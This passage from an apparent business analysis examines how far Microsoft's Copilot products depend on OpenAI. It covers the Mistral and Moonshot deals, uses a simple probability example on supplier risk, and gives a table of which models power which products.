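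A good argument for the decision is that programmers who use GitHub Copilot every day find its faults quickly, and records of their work help train Microsoft's models. Otherwise, Microsoft would be paying Anthropic, a competitor, while its own engineers gave Anthropic their most useful feedback. Copilot also offers Claude models, so employees who lose Claude Code may still have access to the model it uses.

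There are also reasonable objections to withdrawing Claude Code. If it helps programmers finish faster, losing it could easily cost Microsoft more in working time than it saves on tokens. Engineers who build Copilot also need to know what its strongest competitors do well. And if staff have to use Copilot, their use of it is weak evidence of its quality, because it doesn't show whether they would choose it. Semafor did not report how many people lost access or whether their work slowed down.

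### Mistral and Moonshot

On 21 July 2026, Microsoft expanded its partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer in which it first invested in 2024. Microsoft will pay for much of Mistral's new computing capacity in Europe, including thousands of Nvidia's latest chips, in a deal worth several billion dollars. It will get no new shares in return, according to *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc suggests that Microsoft didn't take a new stake because the EU's competition authorities had examined the earlier relationship.

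Under Microsoft's agreement with Mistral, Azure customers can now use Mistral's data centres in France. Microsoft has also added two of Mistral's models to Foundry and to Copilot Studio, where businesses build their own agents. Some European governments and companies want AI that an American supplier can't switch off, and Microsoft will let them run Mistral's models on machines with no outside connection. The agreement mainly gives customers another choice, and there is no sign that Mistral's models have replaced OpenAI's for much of the work in Copilot itself.

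There is much less evidence about Moonshot, a Chinese developer. *牵手Mistral，微软进一步降低对OpenAI的依赖* (陆, 2026) mentions reports from 21 July that Microsoft was testing Moonshot's new Kimi K3 model for possible use in Copilot, but does not name their source. Microsoft probably tests most strong new models, at least to compare them with its own. No one has since announced that Copilot uses Kimi K3.

### Less dependence, or more suppliers?

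Adding a supplier reduces the risk of losing one only if the suppliers can replace each other. Suppose that two model suppliers each have a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, independently of each other. If Copilot can run on either, the chance that it loses both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

If Copilot needs one supplier for chat and the other for editing documents, the chance that some part of it stops working is:

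1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

The second arrangement is riskier than having one supplier, even though it looks more diverse.

Microsoft clearly wants its products to be able to do without any one model. In a July post, Nadella set a rule that a product's test results should keep improving even after Microsoft removes any one model, according to The State of AI. Suleyman wrote that every business must assume that a model it relies on "could disappear", for example because of a security incident or a political dispute. But Microsoft has not published a test of how much worse Copilot becomes without OpenAI's models.

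Microsoft could probably manage without OpenAI for ordinary requests by late 2026, because Anthropic's models are good enough and Microsoft already uses them. It would need enough computing capacity to run them, and it might have to pay much more. Microsoft has the right to keep using OpenAI's models for years, but it has no publicly known equivalent for Claude. Moving difficult work from OpenAI to Anthropic therefore spreads Microsoft's dependence across two suppliers, and Microsoft reduces that dependence only by moving work to its own models.

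Having alternatives also helps Microsoft bargain. It can ask Anthropic for a lower price if the router can send the same requests to other models, even if Microsoft never switches. Using other models in its products does not change how much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI as a customer.

### What still runs mainly on OpenAI's models

Microsoft does not publish how its traffic divides between suppliers. The last report on this, in July, was that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic, according to Stan. The announcements since then suggest the following for late 2026:

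| Product | Main source of models |
|---|---|
| Copilot's chat and agents in Microsoft 365 | OpenAI, with Anthropic for some work |
| Word | OpenAI, with Anthropic as an option |
| Excel and Outlook | OpenAI and Anthropic for difficult tasks, Microsoft for a growing number of routine ones |
| GitHub Copilot | Uncertain, with heavy use of OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Bing Image Creator, and call-centre voices in Dynamics 365 | Microsoft |

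GitHub Copilot's reliance on OpenAI is the hardest to judge. Copilot had run mainly on OpenAI's models since 2021, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, a newsletter article from June. By late July, "millions" of its 50 million users had tried Microsoft's coding model, so that model may now handle a large share of simple requests. Developers with hard problems can still choose the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

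Microsoft will probably need models from OpenAI or Anthropic for the most difficult work in Copilot for some time. On the October earnings call, Microsoft said it wants its own models to come close to the leading ones within three to six months of their release, according to AlphaSense. Even if it manages this, it will still rely on the other companies' models during those months.
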